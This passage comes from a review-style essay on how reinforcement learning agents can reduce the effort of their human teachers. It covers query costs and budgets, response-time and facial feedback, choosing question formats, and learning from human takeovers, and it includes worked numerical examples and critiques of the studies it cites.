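The only clear benefit of comparisons was lower physical effort. That is valuable, especially for older or disabled users, but it is little evidence that comparisons are mentally easier than demonstrations. With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The two groups also came from separate experiments, and the people who made comparisons watched a simulated arm on a screen. Finally, the researchers told the robot which goal was underspecified. A robot that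 worked this out itself and got it wrong would direct the teacher's attention to the wrong thing.

### Teaching while doing something else

In most of these experiments, giving feedback was the person's main job. Outside the laboratory, a teacher may also be working alongside the robot or controlling part of it. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, Mathewson and Pilarski asked 13 people to give a simulated robot feedback while also sending it control signals from their muscles. People had to tense and relax their right forearm in time with one of the robot's elbows, while an armband measured the muscle activity. The robot used this signal to learn to move its other elbow to match, and people rewarded or punished it by pressing keys with their left hand.

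When people did both jobs, they gave feedback less often. The drop was most noticeable when the first elbow moved and they had to adjust their own arm. Feedback would arguably have been most useful then, since the robot only had to hold still for most of each cycle. Several people said they found it hard to concentrate on both jobs.

However, neither the total amount of feedback nor the quality of the muscle signals differed significantly between the two conditions. Only a large difference would have shown up, because there were just 13 participants and their habits varied widely, with some giving far more than 400 feedback signals in a run of about five minutes and others far fewer. Mathewson and Pilarski also designed the task not to be too demanding. Their results suggest that people can teach and control at once when both jobs are easy, though the timing of their feedback suffers somewhat.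 Doing both is harder when people are supervising a robot that might do damage.

Someone with other work to do also has to decide when to stop and give feedback, unless the system decides for them. Coroiu and colleagues compared the two arrangements in virtual reality. For up to 15 minutes, 44 people sorted objects into crates while a humanoid robot carried the crates back and forth. Participants could approve or disapprove of the distance the robot kept from people and other robots. For 21 of them, a question about this distance appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened the question themselves whenever they wanted.

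| | System asks | Person chooses when |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Average share of approvals | 93% | 78% |

The people who chose when to answer gave fewer answers, but their approval was more closely related to how safe they later said they had felt around the robot. There was also weak evidence that their answers better reflected how close the robot had come to hitting them.

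Coroiu and colleagues found no credible difference in NASA-TLX workload and conclude that the automatic questions produced more data without extra effort. But the measure could hardly have detected a difference, because people rated the whole session, most of which they spent sorting objects, and four more button presses would barely change their overall impression. The interval for the difference, from −0.78 to 0.48 in normalised units, is also wide enough to include a noticeable effect in either direction. A factory robot that asked questions all day might well tire people.

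The poor quality of the prompted answers may have more to do with timing than with who started the exchange. The question appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, which is a natural moment to approve, and any worrying approach might have happened a minute earlier. Asking immediately after a close pass might produce answers as good as the volunteered ones, and would also get feedback from people who never volunteer any. Coroiu and colleagues had to exclude four participants who gave no feedback.

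### What a slow answer reveals

Response time can also give the agent a clue to how strongly the teacher prefers one clip over another, which the choice alone doesn't show. People usually choose quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are close.

Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model. While a person is deciding between A and B, the evidence in their mind starts at zero and wanders up and down at random, with an average drift of u per second towards A. If it reaches a barrier at +a, they choose A, and if it reaches −a, they choose B. The drift u is the strength of the preference, and it is negative if they prefer B. A cautious person has a larger a, because they want more evidence before they answer. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the averages over many answers are

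mean choice = tanh(au)
mean decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au),

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as au grows. Dividing the first by the second gives

mean choice / mean decision time = u/a.

If a person's caution stays the same, this ratio is proportional to the strength of their preference. The table shows the model's predictions for a = 1.

| Strength of preference, u | Share of answers for A | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Ratio |
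|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 seconds | 0.5 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 seconds | 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.48 seconds | 2 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 seconds | 3 |

Decision times are most useful in the bottom two rows. If the agent asked about each of those pairs 20 times, the person would probably choose A every time, so the choices alone could not show which preference was stronger. But the decision times differ by almost a third.

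Decision time is shorter than response time, because the person also needs time to take in the question and press the key. If that takes 0.4 seconds and the agent doesn't subtract it, the ratios in the last two rows become 1.09 and 1.36. Their order is still right, but the second preference now looks 24 per cent stronger than the first, when it is really 50 per cent stronger.

Shen Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used the ratio in a system that must find a person's favourite among a fixed set of options within a time limit. The system asks about pairs of options, estimates how much the person values each feature, and repeatedly drops the options that look worst. Using decision times as well as choices made the system more likely to find the favourite on all three datasets tested. Subtracting the time for reading and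 key-pressing made little difference. When preferences were weak, decision times added little but did no harm.

These were simulations. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each real person's choices and response times, then used the model to generate new answers. The simulated people therefore behaved exactly as the method assumes and were never distracted. Shen Li and colleagues acknowledge that reliable response times may be hard to get from online workers, whose attention varies.

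Their method averages repeated answers to the same question, but an agent that learns from thousands of different clips may see each pair only once. It then has to predict the average decision time for each pair, and any error in that prediction carries over to the preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, found a way to make such errors nearly harmless. They start with a rough estimate r̂ of the preference, for instance from choices alone, and then look for the r that minimises the average of

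(Y − (T − t)r̂ − rt)²,

where Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the actual decision time and t is the predicted one. Without the middle term, a prediction that is 20 per cent too long turns a true preference of 2 into 1.67. With it, and with a rough estimate of 1.8, the answer is 1.97. The remaining error depends on the product of the two mistakes, so it is small when both are moderate.

Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, where it recovered preferences more accurately than it did from choices alone. Here too, a program produced both the choices and the response times. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats response time as a sign of preference strength, and notes that people already read each other's hesitation this way, for instance when they bargain.

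Impatience could distort these estimates. Suppose a tired teacher stops caring about accuracy, and their a falls from 1 to 0.5. A preference of 1 now gives a ratio of 2, so the agent would conclude that the teacher feels twice as strongly when they are only hurrying. Choices alone would make the preference look half as strong, because hurried answers are less consistent. Multiplying the two estimates would cancel the error, since (u/a) × (au) = u². Shen Li and colleagues tried an estimator of this kind and found it less reliable than the simple ratio, but each of their simulated people stayed equally cautious throughout, so the test could not show this advantage. Until someone tests these methods with teachers who are getting tired, it is safer to use response times from short sessions and to discard answers that took implausibly long.

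### Reading faces and brain signals

An agent could save its teacher even more effort by using reactions that people have anyway. Metz and colleagues describe facial expressions as implicit feedback, which the agent has to interpret, unlike explicit feedback, which people give on purpose. Interpretation introduces errors, which may outweigh the effort saved.

For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues filmed 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, as they taught a TAMER agent to play a version of the video game Mario by pressing keys. The researchers told some visitors that the agent would also learn from their facial expressions. It actually learned only from the key presses, because interpreting faces accurately enough in real time was too difficult.

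The researchers then used recordings of 498 people to train a neural network to predict from a person's face whether they were rewarding or punishing the agent. The predictions were more accurate for people who thought their expressions counted, because these people tended to exaggerate them. Predictions were also more accurate when teachers competed with each other. In a simulation, an agent learned from the predicted feedback alone.

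Facial feedback may save less effort than these results suggest. Exaggerating every smile for the camera takes effort, perhaps more than pressing a key. The network also learned only from moments when people were pressing a key, so it may not work well on the expressions of a teacher who has stopped pressing, which is when the agent would most need another source of feedback.

Suppose a key press is right 95 per cent of the time and a reading of the teacher's face 70 per cent of the time. By a rough calculation, the agent then needs about nine readings to learn as much as it would from one press. By Bayes' rule, a key press signalling approval multiplies the odds that an action was good by 19, and a smile multiplies them by 2.3, so it takes about 3.5 more smiles than frowns to match one press. Ten readings of a good action give an average surplus of only four smiles, because three of the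 ten are wrong. Using facial reactions may still be worthwhile, since they take the teacher no extra effort. More readings won't help, however, if the errors are systematic. For example, a teacher who frowns when concentrating will seem to disapprove of every difficult move.

Brain signals involve the same trade-off, and the person also has to wear sensors. Coroiu and colleagues cite one study of robot learning that used brain signals. They warn that when feedback needs this much processing, it becomes harder to tell what shaped the reward the robot receives.

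Implicit signals look more promising as an addition to key presses than as a replacement. Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to interpret its user's facial expressions while choosing between grips, and so needed less explicit feedback. The experiment had only one user, who was well trained.

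## When is it worth asking the teacher?

Every kind of feedback takes some effort, so an agent that sends queries should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth the teacher's time. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise by putting a price on each query. At every step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to pay a cost c to see the reward for it. It tries to maximise the expected value of

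Σ γᵗ(rₜ − c qₜ),

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and qₜ is 1 if the agent asks and 0 if it does not. Rewards count towards the total even when the agent does not see them.

A designer can instead set a feedback budget, an alternative that *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (2021) contrasts with a price. The agent then maximises reward alone but may ask at most B times:

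Σ qₜ ≤ B.

When a teacher has agreed to answer 50 questions and then leave, the designer can give the agent a budget of 50 questions. A penalty for each question is more suitable when the teacher could always answer one more but would rather do something else. The penalty is harder to set, because the designer has to express a person's time in the same units as the task reward. But an agent with only a budget has no reason to ask fewer questions than the budget allows.

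### What an answer is worth

Suppose an agent has 20 steps left and can take action A or action B. One action earns one more unit of reward per step than the other, and the agent is 70 per cent sure that A is the better one. Getting an answer from the teacher reduces the agent's total reward by 5 units.

If the agent doesn't ask, it takes A at every step. If the teacher confirms A, the agent gains nothing. If the teacher says B, which has a 30 per cent chance, the agent switches and earns one more unit at every remaining step. A certain, instant answer is therefore worth 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the agent should ask.

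Now suppose answers take two steps to arrive and come only 80 per cent of the time. The agent has 18 steps left to use the answer, so asking is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 18 = 4.32. That is less than 5, so the agent should not ask.

The teacher's mistakes also matter. If the teacher is right with probability p, switching actions on their advice gains one unit per step with probability 0.3p and loses one with probability 0.7(1 − p), so the average gain per step is 0.3p − 0.7(1 − p) = p − 0.7.

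| Teacher's answers | Value of asking once | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, instant | 6 | Yes |
| Always right, two steps late, 80% chance of reply | 4.32 | No |
| Right 90% of the time, instant | 4 | No |
| Right 70% of the time, instant | 0 | No |

This teacher has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time, and answer at once, to justify the interruption.

The calculation includes the full cost of 5 units even if no answer comes. If the whole cost came from answering, an 80 per cent chance of a reply would make the expected cost 4, and the late answer would be worth having. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) therefore assign separate costs to notifying a person, answering and waiting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also subtracts one cost for asking and another for answering. In the example,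 the agent should ask if notifying costs 1 and answering costs 4, since the expected cost is 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. It should not ask if notifying costs 2 and answering costs 3, since the expected cost is then 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4. So a message that the teacher can read at leisure may be worth sending when an alarm would not be.

Krueger and colleagues assume that the agent sees the reward immediately. They acknowledge that this requires a person to be on call, which is costly in itself.

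### Looking more than one question ahead

The value of an answer falls as time runs out. With 16 steps left instead of 20, even the perfect answer is worth only 4.8. Krueger and colleagues conclude that, when an agent repeatedly chooses among the same few actions, it should ask for a while and then stop for good. An agent that doesn't ask learns nothing, so at the next step it faces the same choice with less time to benefit from an answer. This reasoning holds only if the penalty for asking stays constant. If the teacher is busy now but will be free in an hour, waiting can make sense.

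Valuing questions one at a time can also make an agent stop asking too early. Suppose the teacher is right only 65 per cent of the time, but each question subtracts only 0.1 units from the reward. One answer is worthless, because A remains the better bet even if the teacher says B. But if two independent answers both favour B, the probability of B rises to about 60 per cent. Asking twice and switching to B only if both answers favour it gains 0.82 units on average, before subtracting 0.2 for the questions. An agent that considers only the next question would never ask it. However, the second answer helps only if the teacher's errors are independent, and someone who has misunderstood the task will probably repeat the mistake.

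Krueger and colleagues' solution is to estimate how many queries it would take for the agent to change its mind. Their agent asks only if

c × m < α × R,

where m is the estimated number of queries needed to bring the second-best action level with the favourite, R is the expected loss from committing to the favourite now, and α is a setting that the designer chooses. In simulations of 10,000 steps, with query costs of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative but coped better with changes in the cost.

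Learning is harder when the agent incurs a penalty c each time it asks to see a reward. Over n steps, the unavoidable loss in the worst case grows as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when there is no penalty. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 rather than 1,000 over a million steps. Testing an action that is only slightly worse than the best one normally adds very little to the loss, but here every test also adds c, however close the two actions are.

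When an agent moves through different states, it can save queries by not asking about rewards it will collect whatever it does. A chess program has no reason to ask how good the opening position is, since every game starts there. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, a program supplied all the rewards. One experiment used a small world where a long corridor splits at the end, so only the last two states are worth asking about. Algorithms that estimated the value of each answer did better there than those that asked about every state equally often. In a plain chain of ten states, the same algorithms earned more task reward but asked so many questions that they did worse overall.

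The layout of the task therefore matters as much as the penalty for asking. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, a follow-up by Schulze and Evans (2018), gives an example with the fork at the start. Every later reward then helps determine which branch to take, so the agent should ask about all of these rewards.

### When the teacher may be away

A teacher may also be entirely unavailable. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that see a reward only under certain conditions, such as when a supervisor is present. If the supervisor leaves, the agent sees no reward, but the task has not changed. The agent treats a missing reward as unknown, not as zero, and can learn where and when it is likely to see one.

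*Beyond Optimism* (2024) illustrates this with a row of cells and a button that turns monitoring on. Monitoring lets the agent see its rewards but also reduces its total reward. Once the agent knows where the reward is, its best policy is to go there with monitoring off, because the reward counts even when the agent can't see it. To discover that policy, however, the agent first has to press the button and lose some reward.

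Some rewards may never become visible, perhaps because nobody is ever available in the evening. Kazemipour and colleagues' agent tries hard to observe each reward, then assumes the worst about any it still hasn't seen. In their example, one path leads to a snake, another to gold, and a third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can never see the result of the third path, so it chooses the gold. They proved a limit on how much experience the agent needs to reach this cautious policy, and the agent learned faster than an earlier method in more than four dozen simulated benchmarks.

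Their method assumes that an absent supervisor would have given the same rewards as a present one. This is doubtful if people judge an action against the agent's usual behaviour, as MacGlashan and colleagues found, because that behaviour may have changed by the time the supervisor returns. A cautious agent also gives up every option that its teacher never happens to judge, including the good ones.

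If the agent has other work to do, it can ask and keep working while it waits. Wang and colleagues model AI agents that carry out tasks for a person but lack some information. These agents do not learn by reinforcement, but they face the same decision about when to interrupt. In one example, the person is available half the time, and the agent can also search old records, which contain the answer half the time. The model assigns a cost of 0.1 to each search, and a cost of 1 each to notifying the person, getting an answer and each period of delay. If the agent asks while the person is away, it searches in the meantime and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The expected costs are as follows.

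| Agent's other work | Ask at once | Search first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30 | 3.10 |
| One period | 3.55 | 3.60 |

An agent with other work to do should ask the teacher at once, because the teacher may answer while the agent works, but an agent with nothing else to do should search first.

But the busy agent saves only 0.05, and asking at once raises the person's chance of having to answer from 50 to 75 per cent. If the penalty for an answer were 1.2 instead of 1, the saving would disappear. A designer who slightly undervalues people's time will therefore build an agent that interrupts them 50 per cent more often for no real benefit.

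Wang and colleagues proved that when several agents share one person, no priority score based on each task alone always puts the right question first. For example, an urgent question may be able to wait if its agent will probably find the answer in the records, leaving the person free for questions only a human can answer. Their method accounts for how the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average result was within 0.07 per cent of the best possible.

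### Spending a fixed budget

Much of the work on budgets concerns programs that teach other programs. In *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), Torrey and Taylor limited how many times a trained agent could advise a learner on which action to take, and the trained agent chose when to give the advice. In Mountain Car and Pac-Man, the effect of the same amount of advice depended on when the agent gave it.

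*Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two of their rules. Early advising uses the whole budget on the first states the learner meets. Importance advising saves it for states where the choice of action matters most. The usual measure of importance is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the difference between the total future rewards that the teacher expects from the best and worst actions. If the best action in a corridor is worth 10 and the worst 9.5, importance is 0.5. At a junction where one turn is worth 10 and the other 0, it is 10. With a threshold of 5, the teacher advises only at the junction. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) points out that this rule needs to know only the current state, the remaining budget and the teacher's own estimates of each action's value.

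Under Torrey and Taylor's mistake-correcting rule, the learner announces its next action, and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the action is wrong. If the learner already turns the right way at the junction eight times out of ten, a budget of 10 pieces of advice lasts about 50 visits instead of 10.

Early advising is cruder but works well when the learner is a neural network, especially with a small advice budget. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes this to the large influence of early experience, since good early examples give the network steadier learning targets. In Yu and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments, advice concentrated at the start of training was far more efficient than advice spread throughout or given mainly at the end. Early advising also suits human teachers, who are likely to be freshest at the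 start.

Yu and colleagues also found that agents taught by their ten volunteers did better than agents taught by a program with perfect knowledge of one winning strategy. The program marked down any move that did not fit that strategy, even if it was part of another way to win, while people could approve of several good strategies. Results from simulated teachers can therefore underestimate how much people's advice helps, although a program never gets tired or distracted.

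A budget of messages is also a poor measure of human effort. A mistake-correcting teacher has to check the learner's intended action at every important state, even if the teacher usually stays silent. A program can do this easily, but a person has to watch all the time. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), Amir and colleagues therefore have the learner ask for attention when it estimates that advice might help, and the teacher then decides whether to give any.

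Suppose 50 of a task's 1,000 steps are important. If the learner flags 100 steps, including 40 of the important ones, the teacher looks 100 times instead of 1,000 but misses ten chances to help. Amir and colleagues found that sharing the initiative this way required less of the teacher's attention, while the learner gained about as much as when the teacher watched constantly. Their teachers were also trained programs. Robots that ask a supervisor to take over divide the work in the same way.

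### Asking when progress stalls

The learner still needs a way to decide when to ask. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) use the learner's rate of improvement. Their method, SPARQ, asks when performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It then waits for a cooling-off period before asking again, and stops when the budget runs out. They tested it on a simulated robot arm learning to pick up a cube, with a program as the teacher.

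| When the agent asks | Success rate | Share of budget used | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

SPARQ matched the success rate of constant asking with half the queries, but so did asking at random, with slightly fewer queries and a higher return. Muraleedharan and J H explain that the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any moment. They argue that SPARQ learned more steadily than random asking and avoided bursts of questions that might tire a person. The second advantage is plausible but untested, because their teacher could not tire.

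Constant asking has the highest return in the table because the penalty for each query was only 0.05 units. Even the agent that always asked used only about 1.3 queries per successful attempt. By a rough calculation, the penalty would have to be about 9 units per query before SPARQ did better than constant asking.

Under the stalling rule, an agent also keeps asking after it has mastered the task, because it has stopped improving, just like an agent that is stuck. Muraleedharan and J H suggest turning off queries once the success rate has stayed high for long enough. That requires a measure of success that does not depend on the teacher, and many of the tasks that most need a human teacher have no such measure.

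### Can the agent judge its own questions?

A more selective agent would compare the likely benefit of each possible question. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a procedure for agents built on large language models. The agent drafts a few questions, generates plausible replies to each, and estimates how much those replies would improve its final choice. It subtracts a penalty for asking each question, asks the one with the highest remaining value, and repeats until no question is worth its penalty or the budget runs out.

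This works only if the estimates are good. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared agents limited to one, two or three questions per session with agents whose questions also had to pass a value-of-information test. Both groups asked about equally often, but the agents with the test scored 4.5 points lower on task reward. Among the questions that passed, the estimated value had no rank correlation with a judge's rating of their value.

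The test in that study estimated how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty, not how much reward it would bring. The result is therefore evidence against one way of estimating an answer's value, but little evidence against the principle of weighing that value against the burden of asking. It does show that an agent using a formula that looks rational can ask worse questions than an agent with a simple limit on how many it can ask.

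### Choosing the form of the question

The agent may also be able to choose how the person should answer. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a robot that knows its task but not which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. It can ask for approval, corrections, rankings or demonstrations, among other formats. It groups similar states, asks more often about groups where its predictions have been wrong, and chooses the format f with the highest score:

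ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / n(f)).

Here ψ(f) is the chance of a reply in format f, C(f) is the burden that replying places on the person, t is the current round, and n(f) is the number of replies so far in that format. V(f) measures how far the robot's predictions still differ from people's labels after it has learned from that format. Anand and Saisubramanian call V(f) information gain, but a smaller value is better because the score divides by it. The second term favors formats that the robot has rarely used.

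Suppose corrections take 4 units of effort, have a 50 per cent chance of a reply and leave a difference of 0.1. Approvals take 1 unit, have a 90 per cent chance and leave a difference of 0.5. Without the second term, corrections score 0.5 / (0.1 × 4) = 1.25 and approvals score 0.9 / (0.5 × 1) = 1.8, so the robot asks for approval. If the chance of a correction rose to 80 per cent, corrections would score 2 and the robot would ask for them instead.

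In four simulated tasks, this method avoided side effects as well as or better than the alternatives, which included always choosing the format that took the least effort or the one most likely to get a reply. Simulated people gave the feedback in three tasks. The fourth, the Atari game Freeway, used demonstrations and eye movements from the Atari-HEAD recordings. No one answered the robot's questions live, so the results don't show whether people would accept switching between formats.

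The method could work poorly with real teachers for two reasons. It treats the chance of a reply as constant, although people usually give less feedback over time. And because n(f) counts replies rather than requests, a format keeps its large bonus when the person ignores it. The robot may therefore keep asking for demonstrations from someone who doesn't intend to give any, using up some of its budget with each request.

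### How many questions are enough?

Mathematical bounds can show how the number of questions depends on the task and the teacher. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, analyse an agent that first explores without any rewards. It then selects a set of states and actions and asks the teacher whether each action is good or bad. To choose them, it repeatedly looks for the case on which the reward functions that still fit its earlier choices disagree most. With high probability, it can find a nearly optimal policy after a number of questions of the order of

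H × dim² / Δ²,

leaving out constants and logarithms. H is the number of steps in an episode, and dim measures the complexity of the rule behind the teacher's answers. If that rule is a weighted sum of features, dim is at most roughly the number of features. Δ is the margin by which the teacher beats a coin toss, so a teacher who is always right at least 80 per cent of the time has a Δ of 0.3.

The teacher's accuracy has a large effect because the bound divides by Δ². For a teacher who is right 60 per cent of the time, Δ is 0.1 and the bound is nine times as high as for one who is right 80 per cent of the time. The number of questions does not depend on how close to optimal the policy has to be. Once the agent has the right label for every action that matters, further improvement comes from exploring more, which takes none of the teacher's time.

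In Kong and Yang's simulations, an agent that chose its questions needed about 70 to come within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 for one that did not. Coming within 0.01 took about 150 questions and 2,000 steps of exploration. White and colleagues' participants rated a clip every 4.3 seconds, and at that pace 150 questions would take about 11 minutes.

The bound relies on strong assumptions. The teacher must be right more often than wrong about every state and action, by at least the margin Δ, and the errors must be independent. If the teacher consistently misjudges one kind of situation, asking more questions will only confirm the mistake. The agent must also know the general form of the teacher's rule in advance. The guarantee could also fail if the teacher gets tired, because Δ may shrink during the session.

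Late answers do no harm, because the agent chooses all its questions before it receives any replies. The teacher can therefore answer the questions in several sittings.

### Are the most informative questions the hardest?

Asking about the cases that most divide the possible reward functions can produce questions that nobody can answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a household robot that is learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. If it tries to halve the range, it will ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A reliable answer would rule out half the possibilities, but the person can't tell the two speeds apart.

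Bıyık and colleagues showed that a popular method called volume removal has this flaw in an extreme form. Its mathematical objective is highest when the two options are identical, even though the answer then carries no information. They argue that the method worked in practice because computers usually failed to find this maximum.

Their alternative is to maximise information gain, which they write as

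H(answer) − average of H(answer | preferences).

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences, so it represents how hard the choice is for the person. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

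Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the person likes fast or slow movement. The percentages in this table are only illustrative.

| Speeds on offer (metres per second) | Chance that the person picks the one they prefer | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 52% | 1 bit | 0.999 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 4 and 6 | 75% | 1 bit | 0.811 bits | 0.189 bits |
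| 1 and 9 | 95% | 1 bit | 0.286 bits | 0.714 bits |

Informative questions can also be easier to answer. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, robots that chose questions to maximise information gain learned faster than those that used volume removal, and people in a user study with a real robot found the information-gain questions easier.

The advantage is greatest at the start. Once the robot knows that the person likes speeds between 4 and 6, it can learn little from comparing 1 with 9, and questions about finer differences are more useful. Bıyık and colleagues therefore add a stopping rule. The robot subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and stops when even the best question scores below zero. This rule looks only one question ahead, but unlike the earlier example with the unreliable teacher, it does not stop too soon. Information gain counts every change in the robot's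 beliefs, even one too small to change its behaviour, and questions of this kind become less informative as the robot learns.

But information can be useless. A robot might learn how someone feels about a situation that it can't avoid, and Krueger and colleagues' agent would rightly not ask about that. The designer also has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of someone's time, which is hardly easier than expressing that time in units of reward.

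In this method, "easy" means only that one option is clearly better. Such a choice can still take effort if the person has to weigh several goals. Merker and colleagues' robot also chose its questions by information gain, and its more informative questions took the teachers no less effort.

Their simulations also show that information gain depends on the robot's existing beliefs. If careless demonstrations have left it with a confident but wrong estimate of what the person wants, it wastes its first questions correcting that estimate. Merker and colleagues had the robot discard its beliefs about neglected goals and assume that irrelevant objects did not matter. After five questions, it performed 13 per cent better on average than a robot that had kept its original beliefs. Removing false confidence before asking questions may therefore save a teacher more effort than choosing the questions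 more cleverly.

### When questions become a nuisance

All these calculations become less reliable if the questions themselves change how people answer. Bignold and colleagues report that Cakmak and Thomaz found people became bored and frustrated when a learning system kept asking them questions. Some said they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. Users of a film recommendation system reacted similarly when it repeatedly asked whether its suggestions were right.

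Bignold and colleagues note that it is unclear how far this applies to interactive reinforcement learning, where many systems let the teacher decide when to step in. The variety of questions may also matter more than their number, since people particularly dislike repetitive ones. Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule can account for repetition by making the penalty for a question depend on how many similar ones the person has already answered. Krueger and colleagues likewise suggest that a person could adjust the penalty as the situation changes.

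A rising penalty for questions accounts only for the teacher's annoyance, but a teacher who has stopped thinking also gives worse answers. In the example with 20 steps left, an answer from someone who is right 95 per cent of the time is worth 5 units. If constant questions reduce their accuracy to 80 per cent, the next answer is worth only 2. An agent that still assumes the original accuracy will keep asking and trust the answers as much as before.

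## What happens when a person must watch the agent and step in?

A teacher who supervises an agent has to watch for errors and take over when one occurs, rather than answer questions. Such interventions make up for a weakness of plain demonstrations. If a car learns by copying recordings of a good driver, small mistakes take it to places the recordings don't cover, such as the edge of the road, where it makes bigger mistakes. In an earlier algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the agent does some of the driving and the teacher gives the right action at every step. But the car carries out the teacher's actions only some of the time, which feels like lag in the controls and can make people overcorrect.

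In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the teacher take over the car and keep full control until it was safe again. The program added the teacher's actions during each recovery to its training data, discarded the rest of the drive, and retrained the agent. On a real car weaving between simulated parked cars, this policy had no collisions and never left the road. The policy trained with DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and the one trained by copying alone had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little real-car data for statistical significance.

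Interventions also show where the agent is unreliable. Kelly and colleagues trained several neural networks on the same task, recorded how much the networks disagreed at each takeover, and used the values from later takeovers to set a danger threshold. In simulation, the agent crashed about 12 times as often per metre when it started above this threshold as when it started below.

### Why takeovers come late

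Watching takes as much time when nothing goes wrong as when something does. Suppose each takeover lasts 10 steps. If the agent needs one every 100 steps, the teacher watches 10 steps for every step of training data. Once it needs one only every 1,000 steps, the teacher watches 100 steps for every step of data. As the agent improves, the teacher sees fewer mistakes and trusts it more. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method does not suit tasks where people cannot quickly spot danger and react to it.

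Zhu and colleagues describe late takeovers with a simple rule. The teacher has a private sense of how bad each action is, c(s, a), and steps in when the total over a recent window exceeds a threshold α:

Σ c(sᵢ, aᵢ) > α, summed from i = t − w to t.

A distracted or trusting teacher has a higher threshold. If a car starts to drift and each step adds 0.1 to the total error, a teacher with a threshold of 0.5 acts at step 6, when the total reaches 0.6, and a teacher with a threshold of 2 acts at step 21. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the window covers 31 steps, so the total can't exceed 3.1 and a teacher with a threshold of 3.5 would never respond to the drift. A single very large error would still make all three teachers step in immediately.

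### What late corrections fail to teach

If the teacher takes over just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees at the last moment. It does not learn to stay on the path, because HG-DAgger discards the steps in which the robot left the path.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delayed intervention on training a simulated humanoid. An expert program acted as the teacher because the humanoid's body is too hard for a person to control. They trained HG-DAgger on datasets of equal size that differed in how late the program stepped in. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Attempts ended early about three times as often after training with long delays as with short ones.

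An agent can get some of the missing information from the timing of a takeover. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats the steps just before a takeover as bad and earlier steps, which the teacher let pass, as good enough. The agent learns a cost for each action, which should be above a fixed threshold for bad steps and below it for good enough ones. During a takeover, the teacher's action should have a lower cost than any alternative.

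They tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car and marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. *Learning from Interventions* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reports that the car learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control. On a sharp right turn, it needed 311 steps of human control, compared with 223 for HG-DAgger. But it steered more smoothly afterwards than HG-DAgger, which had learned mainly from abrupt recoveries. Its jerkiness score was 0.0135, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human driver. The timing data therefore made the driving smoother but did not reduce the amount of correction needed.

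In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily the teacher stepped in. An overeager teacher did more work and kept the car from making instructive mistakes, while a passive one gave it too little to learn from.

A fixed window mislabels steps when the delay varies. In the drift example, the teacher with a threshold of 2 takes over at step 21. If only the last five steps count as bad, the agent treats the first 16 steps of drifting as good enough. A much longer window would label all the drifting as bad, but when a teacher takes over promptly, it would also label many steps of good driving as bad.

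### Learning from Delayed Interventions

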